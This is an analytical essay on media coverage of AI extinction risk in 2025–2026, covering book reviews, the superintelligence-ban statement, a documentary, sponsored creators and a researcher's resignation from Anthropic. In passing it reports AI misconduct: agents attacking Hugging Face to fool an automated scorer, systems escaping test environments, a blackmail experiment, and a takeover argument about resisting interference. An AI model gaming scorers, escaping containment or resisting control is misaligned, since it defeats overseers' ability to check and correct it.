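*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with how companies make AI. Developers use gradient descent, an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts an enormous number of values until the outputs improve. They don't write a modern system line by line, and they don't understand what most of its values do. Training rewards useful behaviour but doesn't let developers choose the goals behind it, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect those goals to differ from what anyone wanted. They argue that such a machine would seek resources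 and resist interference, a tendency called instrumental convergence, and that people would lose the conflict. As Yudkowsky had argued in *Time*, people would get no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, and that governments must prevent this worldwide. Between the argument and the proposals, they tell a fictional story of how one such AI might take over.

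The publisher describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an instant New York Times bestseller and one of The New Yorker's best books of 2025. Several celebrities endorsed it.

### How eight reviewers treated it

Some reviewers presented the argument and asked readers to judge it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review in India's World, calls the book "a detailed argument" for why humanity may be close to destroying itself by accident, and explains the step about gradient descent. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in The Argument, rejects the usual practice of reflecting on the author and the cultural moment. The reviewer writes that when a book claims everyone will die if companies succeed in their current plans, "the only question that matters" is whether the claim is correct.

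Transformer's *Book Review* compares Yudkowsky to a figure from Greek tragedy, because he set out to build a superhuman mind, came to fear it, and then found that his warnings drew others to the project. The reviewer thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be a wake-up call, but complains that the prose makes it "such a chore to read".

Scott Alexander writes at Astral Codex Ten that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reaches "new heights of unambivalence", and he presents this bluntness as a strategic decision. Campaigners who prefer small steps think moderate language keeps universities, companies and governments willing to talk to them. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and might act if somebody stated the case plainly. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his explanation is useful because readers might otherwise take the bluntness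 for a trait of character.

The review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky declared survival "unattainable" and proposed "death with dignity". The reviewer observes that much has changed in AI since then, but Yudkowsky's "pessimism has remained stable". This may mean that he isn't responding to evidence, or that nothing since 2022 has counted strongly against his view. The reviewer also discusses three unsettled questions on which the argument depends.

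Shariatmadari (2025) tests the book's appeal to history in his Guardian piece, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. The book lists dangers that people wrongly played down, such as leaded petrol and Chornobyl. He answers with predicted disasters that never came, including Malthus's famines and the Y2K computer bug, and recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Y2K is an awkward example, since programmers spent years fixing the faults beforehand. Shariatmadari doesn't treat Yudkowsky's failed prediction as a refutation, because a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right", and he adds that everybody has a motive to disbelieve this warning.

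The most hostile of the eight reviews is The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, which dismisses the book as "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis" and worse geopolitics. It also raises a serious objection to the proposed ban on AI development. If nuclear powers promise to attack countries that break the ban, they may start a war that would itself kill everyone. The reviewer asks sarcastically whether China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. Vice had raised much the same problem about Yudkowsky's Time essay in 2023, and he has never had an entirely satisfactory answer to it. But the objection applies only to the ban, and the danger could be real even if there is no safe way to enforce one.

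Clara Collier, who knows the safety debate from the inside, wrote a more damaging review, *More Was Possible*, for the magazine Asterisk. She finds the book more up to date and accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". She complains of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that the authors never fully explain. A newcomer persuaded by the book would have trouble noticing these gaps.

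### Whether the hostile reviewers were less accurate

The clearest misstatement is in The Spectator, whose reviewer says Yudkowsky and Soares want nuclear powers to track all AI research and strike "any country engaging in such practices". Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international agreement against work that could lead to superintelligence, with force as a last resort against a country that refuses to stop. As with the Time essay, a critic had a good objection to the real proposal but weakened it by leaving out the conditions.

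El Louadi (2025) makes a similar error in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, an academic preprint that attacks both works, writing that they claim superintelligence "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete within the next decade". *AI 2027* has an ending in which this doesn't happen, and its authors were unsure of the dates. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain about the outcome, but only if somebody builds superintelligence, and they don't say when that will happen. El Louadi also claims that such warnings distract from surveillance and the power of a few companies.

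Friendlier reviewers made no comparably large errors. Hostile critics therefore did worse in this sample, but it consists of eight reviews and one preprint, and only one of the reviews was hostile throughout. One careful hostile review or careless friendly one would change the result. Collier, for example, was severe without caricaturing the book. Familiarity with the subject may matter more than sympathy for the authors, though eight reviews are too few to tell.

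### The objection from people who share the fear

El Louadi's main empirical objection is that, by November 2025, no AI had shown sustained self-improvement without human direction. He was right that the authors were extrapolating. METR later estimated that AI was already responsible for most of a large acceleration at Anthropic, which weakens the objection, although people were still directing that work.

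A stronger objection is that, although superintelligence would be dangerous, people could have help from weaker AI in dealing with it. Researchers could first build an AI of roughly human ability, check that it is honest, and have it help align more powerful systems. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote in January 2026 that there was "a decent shot" at such an assistant, and hoped it could then solve the rest of the problem quickly. If that is a realistic possibility, "everyone dies" is too strong, even for someone who believes that everyone would probably die. Collier's complaint about unexplained premises is also strongest on this point, because the book's conclusion depends on people being unable to learn from weaker systems what they need to know about stronger ones.

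Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the plan to have AI solve alignment is circular. They argue that an AI too weak to be dangerous won't be able to solve a problem that has defeated the best human researchers, and that people would have to align an AI capable of solving it before they could trust its answer. Their argument is strong if AI gains the ability to do alignment research and the ability to deceive people at the same time. It is weaker if researchers can build a system that is good at alignment research and reliably honest, or if they can check its work more easily than they could do it themselves.

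Nobody has yet tried this with an AI near the required level. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scorer are a bad sign, but they had reduced safeguards and weren't trying to do alignment research. The forecasters have become less hopeful about the time available. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies "are not on track to align" an AI able to replace their researchers, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They still don't claim that everyone will certainly die, but the government action they want is now much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares proposed.

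## Celebrities, films and paid online creators

Several celebrities endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* when it came out in September 2025. Over the following year, musicians, actors and a prince signed a call for a ban on superintelligence, and online creators with large followings accepted money to explain AI risk.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must have given its "strong" buy-in. A preamble lists their concerns, which range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to "even potential human extinction".

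Unlike the institute's 2023 pause letter, the statement has no time limit and no footnotes that people could dispute. It leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus and how much support would count as buy-in.

Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed the statement, as did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the former Trump aide Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI also signed. A newsletter from the Future of Life Institute also lists the actor Natasha Lyonne and the musicians Kate Bush and Grimes, whose pun on Roko's basilisk had once led gossip columns to write about it. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The total was more than twice that of the pause letter.

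The list is so varied that the statement is hard to dismiss as the work of one party or company, but the signatories understood it in different ways. Chase Hardin collected their comments in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry said superintelligence would "by definition" be a power nobody could understand or control. If he is right, scientists can never reach the consensus that the statement requires, and the prohibition would be permanent. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said companies use "superintelligence" to mean software that imitates people, grooms children and sells advertising. Many parents would share his complaint, but it has little to do with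 a machine that outperforms everyone at essentially every mental task.

The press release also exaggerated the institute's own poll. In that poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone outside the 5%, including anyone undecided, as an opponent.

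### Whom the headlines named

Prince Harry appeared in more of the headlines about the 2025 call for a ban on AI superintelligence than any scientist. Associated Press' *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* (2025) named only the couple. Fiji's FBC News ran *Prince Harry joins call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) under "Entertainment". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named a researcher. Fortune ran the Associated Press story by O'Brien (2025) as *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, and the full headline referred to a ban on superintelligence "before it destroys the world".

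Other outlets named no individuals in their headlines. AFP ran *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), TechCentral.ie ran *'Godfathers' of modern AI join call for cooling off of superintelligence research* (2025) and Semafor ran *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), though Semafor put pictures of Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon under its headline.

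None of these seven headlines included a condition for lifting the ban. Four of the outlets gave conditions in their opening sentences, but each changed them slightly.

| Outlet | When the ban could end | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | When companies can deploy the technology safely and scientists broadly agree | Public support is missing |
| AFP | When it is "reliably safe and controllable, and has public buy-in" | Scientific consensus is missing |
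| FBC News | When "the public demands it and science paves a safe way forward" | The public must demand superintelligence, not just accept it |
| TechCentral.ie | When there is "strong public backing" and "full scientific consensus" | "Broad" consensus became "full" |

AFP took its wording from the institute's press release, which it quoted as though it were the open letter, so the institute is partly to blame for the change. Russell might object to the word "ban", but it is a fair paraphrase of "prohibition" if the conditions follow soon after. "Urge end" is less fair because it suggests that the signatories want nobody ever to build superintelligence, which is true of some of them but isn't in the letter they signed.

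Harry's role was only to draw attention. In his comment for the press release, he said the test of progress is "how wisely we steer", which gives no reason to think superintelligence is dangerous. The reasons had to come from the scientists, but three of the four headlines that named Harry didn't mention the scientists.

### The AI Doc

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* gave the experts more time to speak. In *The AI Doc*, Murray (2026) called the film timely, urgent and funny, and noted that it was an official selection of the 2026 Sundance Film Festival. It opened in cinemas on 27 March. The Oscar winner Daniel Roher directed it with Charlie Tyrell and appears as an expectant father who wants to know what kind of world his son will live in. Ynot Movies' *The AI Doc* (2026) lists Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the people he questions. Bengio, Tristan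 Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also appear, as do two critics of the AI industry, Emily Bender and the journalist Karen Hao.

The word "apocaloptimist" combines "apocalypse" and "optimist", as De Facto Film Reviews explains. In the film, Roher becomes frightened, looks for people who can make him hopeful, and finds that their reassurance doesn't last. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Movie Review*, called the film "a brilliant piece of work". He thought Roher had become afraid for simplified versions of the right reasons and that the optimists had "somewhat fooled" him. Mowshowitz shares the fear, so he was likely to see the hopeful part as a detour.

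Reviewers with less at stake were less enthusiastic. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found more anxiety than technological rigour in the film and recommended Hao's book instead. Sarah G. Vincent Views' *The AI Doc* gave it a positive verdict "by the skin of their teeth", although the reviewer had lost interest within forty minutes. Nonfics' *The AI Doc* argued that the film was really about how issue documentaries work and that AI was "just filling". The cartoonist Jason Chatfield objected to the prominence of the executives, arguing in his title that we should stop letting billionaires "grade their own homework" (Chatfield, 2026).

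Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* gave the film four stars out of five and called it a "delightful, if cloying" version of the "current hysteria". The reviewer came away seeing a choice between doom and salvation. That is a weakness in the film, because giving fear and hope similar weight doesn't tell viewers how likely either outcome is, and most outcomes that experts worry about lie between the two.

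The interviewees were also less famous than campaigners might think. DiCristino (2026), in *THE AI DOC*, wrote that he didn't know who most of them were, apart from Harari. The film's trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by mid-April. The Italian site MeteoWeb made the much larger claim that the documentary itself had collected "millions of views".

### Creators with an audience of their own

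Jeffrey Ladish, who appears in the trailer, left his job as a security engineer at Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI can evade human control. He came to think that the field had enough research on the subject but too few people who could explain it. In spring 2026 he spoke in Berkeley at the closing event of the Frame Fellowship, which trains online creators to talk about AI. The Washington Post described the event in an April article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

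Ladish told the creators to drop terms such as "recursive self-improvement" because nobody outside the field would understand them. He had practised on strangers in bars and airports, telling them, "I think we might all die." This is clearer than the usual language but leaves out the argument for the conclusion. Strangers who ask why will presumably hear some of that argument.

The Frame Fellowship lasted eight weeks, covered flights, housing and meals, and paid a stipend, according to an advertisement titled *The Frame Fellowship*. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, a requirement they could meet by making content about workplace automation rather than extinction. One of its founders reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated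 7 million views. Afterwards, 60% of them received money or contracts from groups including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, a British non-profit. A second group of 14 followed in August, according to *Meet the Fellows*.

ControlAI paid creators to reach a larger audience than its own YouTube channel did. All the videos on that channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration received 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored of SciShow, the science channel of the author and YouTuber Hank Green, received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

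Exaggeration can draw a large audience. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the fellows about a video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment that had flopped at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The company and its employees in the experiment were fictional, so a viewer who saw only the new title would have been badly misled.

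These figures measure attention, and someone can watch a whole video without believing it. Green presented a sponsored episode about AI risk but told the Post that he leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The Future of Life Institute released its poll on the same day as the celebrities' signatures, so the poll can't show whether the celebrities persuaded anyone. To find out whether a famous name changes opinions about AI, researchers would have to show randomly chosen groups the same message with and without that name. View counts can't replace that test, although an early proposal for a creator fellowship at Mox, a San Francisco venue, promised funders about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar.

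### The charge of manufactured alarm

Two different complaints arise about these payments: that they are hidden, and that they produce an alarm nobody would otherwise feel.

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both discussed their spending with the Post, and Green distinguished his sponsored episode from his unsponsored interviews. But viewers may not read newspaper reports about the videos they watch, so they need a clear notice in the video itself. The Post's article doesn't cover what notices the creators gave.

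Critics objected to more than sponsorship. In December 2025, fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* attacked Green for interviewing Nate Soares, though Green said nobody had paid for the interview. The article repeated the distraction claim, presenting fear of AI as a "decoy" from the problems that regulators should address.

Accusations of manufactured alarm intensified when another programme, Plz Don't Kill Us, brought nearly 60 creators to Berkeley for July 2026. They lived there rent-free and had to post a video every day or leave. MIRI paid part of the cost. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that Marc Andreessen called the people behind such efforts a "Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Transformer's publisher runs a fellowship for journalists who cover AI, so the magazine is close to this community, but its account is unflattering.

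The organisers answered that creators could post about anything, and some of the most popular videos had nothing to do with AI. One that did, with more than 6 million views, corrected false claims about how much water data centres use, which does not help to spread alarm about the industry. Ronny Fernandez, one of the organisers, said he would even encourage videos against taking extinction seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the programme's videos and saw none. This can happen without orders from the organisers, because fellows who admire them have an incentive to agree with them, as Fernandez acknowledged.

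When asked whether the programme was artificially producing a popular movement, one fellow, Camden, replied, "That does fit the technical definition." Another fellow argued that artists have always needed somebody's money and that audiences still decide whom they like. His argument is reasonable for entertainment, but viewers deciding whether to fear extinction have more reason to care who chose the subject.

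Andreessen's own side runs similar programmes. a16z's *New Media Fellowship* trains 65 people at a time for eight weeks. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* linked Leading the Future, the political network a16z helps to fund, to several covert accounts that mocked its opponents. One account, "Doomers are dumb", argued with another, "Jonathan Doomer", supposedly a man who had quit his job to warn people about AI. If the link is right, this was a more serious deception than an openly sponsored video, because readers couldn't know that either side had a sponsor.

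### Gates's warning and his proposals

In July 2023, Bill Gates dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity (Fortune, 2023). On 26 August 2026, he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words on his website, arguing that governments weren't preparing for one of the most turbulent periods in history. He worried mainly about jobs, but also about children's development, criminals with powerful tools, and systems that people might struggle to control. He remained optimistic about AI in medicine and education, according to Criminal Law Library Blog's *Bill Gates on the Turbulent AI Era*.

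His proposals were unusually concrete for a celebrity warning. They included a tax on robots that replace workers and a rule reserving some jobs for people even if AI could do them better and more cheaply. He also wanted elected officials, teachers, health workers and others to set limits through a public process, instead of leaving that to AI companies.

Most of the headlines were about the alarm:

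- The New York Times' *Bill Gates warns AI Is more dangerous than big tech will admit* (2026)
- Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026)
- Mediaite's *‘This is Insane!’ Bill Gates Shouts a Five-Alarm Warning*
- SiliconANGLE's *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI and the future of humanity* (2026)
- TechCentral.ie's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* (2026)

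Fortune published two stories by Pringle (2026) on the same day. The headline of one, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, was about a proposal, and the headline of the other, *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, was about the dangers. Hutchinson (2026) wrote that Gates was "hitting the panic button", under a headline about an expert who questioned his remedies. In all, six of the eight headlines were about the warning and two were about what to do.

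The articles were more balanced than their headlines. The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the Times story (2026) mentioned "new taxes and bans" directly below the title, and TechCentral.ie mentioned the reserved jobs in the same place. The headlines' vagueness may have misled readers more than their omission of the proposals did. "More dangerous" could refer to unemployment or to extinction, and SiliconANGLE's story about "the future of humanity" began with the labour market.

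Gates encouraged the dramatic treatment. He told Semafor, in remarks that Mediaite quoted, that he was in shock at being "sort of the first one saying, 'This is crazy. This is insane.'" Musk had been saying something similar for twelve years, and Gates joined him in 2015. Gates may have meant he was the first to say it about jobs.

Science and Culture Today got Gates's proposal backwards. It quoted his plan for a democratic process that would take decisions away from AI companies, then claimed in the next sentence that the plan would give Silicon Valley "the powers of government".

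## The Anthropic resignation of September 2026

Two weeks after Gates published his essay on 26 August 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician with hardly any followers, had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He started at OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. Within days, his seven posts set off a public quarrel that drew in Amodei, Trump and the Chinese government, although the posts revealed no secrets and made no new argument.

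### From Tuesday to Sunday

Coxon spoke to the Wall Street Journal before he posted anything, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) noted. In the newspaper's first report, which To Vima reprinted, he said that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. But he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

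Coxon posted the thread on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, California time. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reproduces most of it. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they thought nobody else would act responsibly.

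The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated the whole thread, including its hopeful part, in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Coxon thought "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more realistic for American companies to agree on a slower pace. He was less confident that the world would avoid a global race, and thought avoiding one might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

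On Wednesday Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability at more than 10% "within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* (2026) reproduces the post, although its wording suggests that Hubinger had also left the company. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

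Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones because, in these replies, two senior people who were staying confirmed publicly what he had written about their beliefs. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had left in February with a letter about a world in peril, as the Czech site Computertrends recalled in *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026).

Within a day of resigning, Coxon had appeared on NBC, CNN and Fox News. Anthropic gave its first statement to CNN. According to Infobae's summary, the company said it had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and wanted a lawful, verifiable way for companies to set the pace of new releases together.

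Amodei went further in an essay on Saturday 12 September, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that outside evaluators get permanent access to AI companies' systems, that the companies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments eventually cooperate worldwide. That weekend he told CNN's Anderson Cooper, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that he refused to give a probability of extinction, because a single number makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice" when it depends on what companies and governments choose to do.

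Amodei's objection to a single number is reasonable, although a person can also estimate which choices people will make, and Hubinger's figure presumably includes such a guess. Amodei was less convincing about Coxon. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026), he said that Coxon "wasn't calling out us", but only the industry's speed. Coxon did praise Anthropic's sincerity in interviews, but he had also written in his first post that Anthropic wasn't acting responsibly.

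### How many people saw it

Reported view counts for the thread differ mostly because journalists checked at different times. Computertrends reported tens of millions of views within a few hours. On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported more than 115 million for the post announcing the resignation. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the total at 169 million by 13 September and calculated that this was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI.

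The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) made a different kind of mistake when it reported that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight". The figure was for views, and one person who sees a post on a phone and again on a laptop can account for two of them. Nobody outside X knows how many people the 169 million views represent, or how many of those people read past the first post.

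Coxon told Wired that his warning spread because of its timing, after a summer in which AI systems had repeatedly escaped from their test environments. The Wall Street Journal's later profile, which Hindustan Times ran as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, likewise described him as having "lit a match" to a pile of worrying developments. Gizmodo's writer was amazed at the reaction to what he called "not-at-all breaking news", and reported that it had frightened the singer Sheryl Crow. His headline used the mocking phrase "AI Doomlord", but his article fairly explained Coxon's concern about the race between companies.

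The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which lists Coxon's resignation under the title *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). A resignation can be news about a hazard, but no AI system had done anything new that day. A researcher who counts such entries to find out whether AI is becoming more dangerous would partly be counting warnings.

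### How 10% within a decade became 10% by 2030

On 21 September, the Irish Times column that joked about pensions combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability. Coxon had given no probability, and Hubinger's covered the period until September 2036. The columnist wrote of a "more than 10 per cent chance of all humans being killed" before the next football World Cup, in 2030, and credited "that specific forecast" to a "whistleblower" researcher at Anthropic. He didn't name the researcher, but people were calling Coxon a "whistleblower", and Hubinger still had his job.

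The column therefore changed both the date and the person. Cutting the period from ten years to less than four makes the forecast much more alarming. If Hubinger had spread a 10% risk evenly over the decade, only about 4% would fall before the summer of 2030. He gave no such breakdown and may expect most of the danger to come early or late in the decade, so nobody can derive his estimate for 2030 from his post. The columnist's closing joke, that humanity's odds of surviving until 2030 are "almost 90 per cent", depends on the mistake.

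The error was easy to make because "decade" can mean ten years or the 2020s. Several other outlets confused the two men or the two periods. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) kept Coxon's date but presented the belief as Coxon's own. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) correctly credited the number to Hubinger but left out the period. The host of NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) asked about Coxon's claim that AI could threaten humanity "within a decade".

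| Version | Whose view | How likely | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's thread | "The people building AI" | It "could" happen | The end of the decade |
| Hubinger's post | His own | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| CBS News | Hubinger's | More than 10% | No date |
| Forlini | Coxon's | It "could" happen | 2030 |
| NDTV Profit | Coxon's | A "significant risk" | Within the next decade |
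| paddo | Hubinger's | More than 10% | This decade |
| The Irish Times | A "whistleblower" at Anthropic | More than 10% | The 2030 World Cup |

The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) made Hubinger's forecast milder by adding a condition that isn't in his post. It reported that he put the risk above 10% if governments didn't regulate more strongly and companies didn't agree to slow down. It also reported that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without such measures.

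Other writers reported the figure correctly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted Hubinger's post and explained that the figure was a personal estimate. Nolan also got it right but compared it with a 2022 survey, in which the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. She called the second figure close to Hubinger's. But the survey's questions set no time limit and Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, so he was probably much more worried than the typical respondent.

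Forlini's change affects how much Coxon's words are worth as evidence, even though Coxon was certainly afraid himself. He told the Wall Street Journal that if a doomer is someone who thinks "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing", then "I'm definitely a doomer." Because he has worked at two AI companies, he is a good witness to what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger and Marks supported his testimony, but he has no comparable way of observing whether AI will kill everyone. "The people building AI" was also too broad, since many researchers put the risk far below Hubinger's figure or at zero.

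### What Coxon said on television

Coxon told Cooper on CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction." He said the worst current models could do was hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure, because they weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people on the scale that extinction would require. He told NBC that present models posed no significant risk and that he was extrapolating to systems about a year away, though it might take two or three years. Hubinger wrote in a second post that he considered the risk from present models low and worried about a superintelligence emerging from AI that improves itself.

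Few headlines mentioned this. International Business Times printed the CNN quotation under a headline about fears that AI "Could Kill Us All by 2030". CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) at least made it clear that he was talking about the future, and said further down that AI is safe to use today. The celebrity gossip site TMZ did better. Its *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) opened by reporting that, according to Coxon, we don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". By contrast, gossip columns in 2018 hardly tried to explain Roko's basilisk.

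A headline about 2030 can be true without mentioning 2026, but many readers use a chatbot every day, and someone who sees only "AI could kill us all" may reasonably wonder whether that chatbot is the danger. Leaving out 2026 also obscures what would count as evidence for Coxon's fear. The one sign he named when NBC asked what the public should watch for was whether AI can make itself smarter without people. He described an AI that, when told to become stronger, studies and rewrites its own code, comes back more capable, and can repeat this a thousand times, faster each time.

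Coxon's description is easy to follow but assumes the point in dispute, that each round of improvement makes the next one quicker. He was more persuasive about how a computer program could affect the physical world. He told Cooper that people can already connect ChatGPT to the lights in their homes, so they could connect a future system to laboratory robots, and that a program can also send emails. To explain why such a system would do harm, he pointed to the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face without being told to, although they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. To get from that attack to extinction, he needed Bostrom's argument about goals and resources, but he gave viewers little of it.

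Some of the drama came from Coxon himself. He told CBS News that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'", whereas safety researchers had complained in 2015 when newspapers illustrated their letter with the Terminator. Coxon also told MS NOW that it could be "lights out" for humanity, and in another interview asked viewers to imagine a million drones activating all over the world, according to Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026). The columnist called him "adept at sound bites" and admitted that journalists had little idea how serious the threat was.

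The word "whistleblower" was also misleading because it suggests that Coxon had exposed wrongdoing. He rejected the label and said he was only repeating in public what researchers say in private. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, although he expected the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. On NBC he defended Amodei's sincerity and argued that people who build AI mean well, but that private companies in a race don't let them act on their good intentions.

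The rest of Forlini's headline was a complaint that Coxon "fails to answer the most essential question", which was what anybody should do. But Coxon had suggested agreements between companies and perhaps a temporary ban, and he told Fox News that international cooperation was the only way out. In his last post he asked other researchers to "call for different conditions". These are answers for companies, governments and their staff. Other readers could still fairly ask what to do, and Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, had just told them that it was "crunch time for humanity".

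### Whether the warning was a sales pitch

Not everyone believed Coxon's promise that this was no marketing stunt. Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public and hoped to do so as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing to go public too, at more than $1 trillion. Investors pay such prices only if they expect the technology to be extraordinarily powerful.

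The conservative site Townhall (2026) called fearmongering about AI a "genius marketing tactic" for the companies that issue the warnings. Thomas Dekeyser, who has written a history of people who refused new machines, told NPR that talk of extinction reinforces the idea of AI as an "ultrapowerful thing", which suits companies looking for immense investment. He also repeated the claim that such talk distracts from present harms, and gave water shortages and rising bills as examples. The host said on air that Anthropic financially supports NPR.

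Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, made the argument most carefully in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He allows that the risks may be real and doesn't accuse Coxon or Amodei of lying, but he argues that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", because a machine that can wipe out civilization can surely answer a customer's emails. He points out that the 2023 pause letter contained similar pleas, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed it.

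In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect magazine, Philip Ball objects to who is setting the terms of the debate. He argues that the industry has taught the public to see its engineers as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, so people accept their fears as readily as their promises. He gives the example of the BBC's *Newsnight*, where Geoffrey Hinton said that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable" and the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

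Ball is right that building a model doesn't make someone an expert on the probability of extinction. But his own examples fit poorly with his claim that the industry imposed the story. He mentions Bostrom's 2014 book, Hawking, and Yudkowsky and Soares. Bostrom, a philosopher, and Hawking, a physicist, had no AI to sell, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the companies from building it. Bostrom invented the paperclip maximizer in 2003, more than a decade before OpenAI existed. So nobody invented the fear to help a share sale in 2026, though a company can still use it for that purpose.

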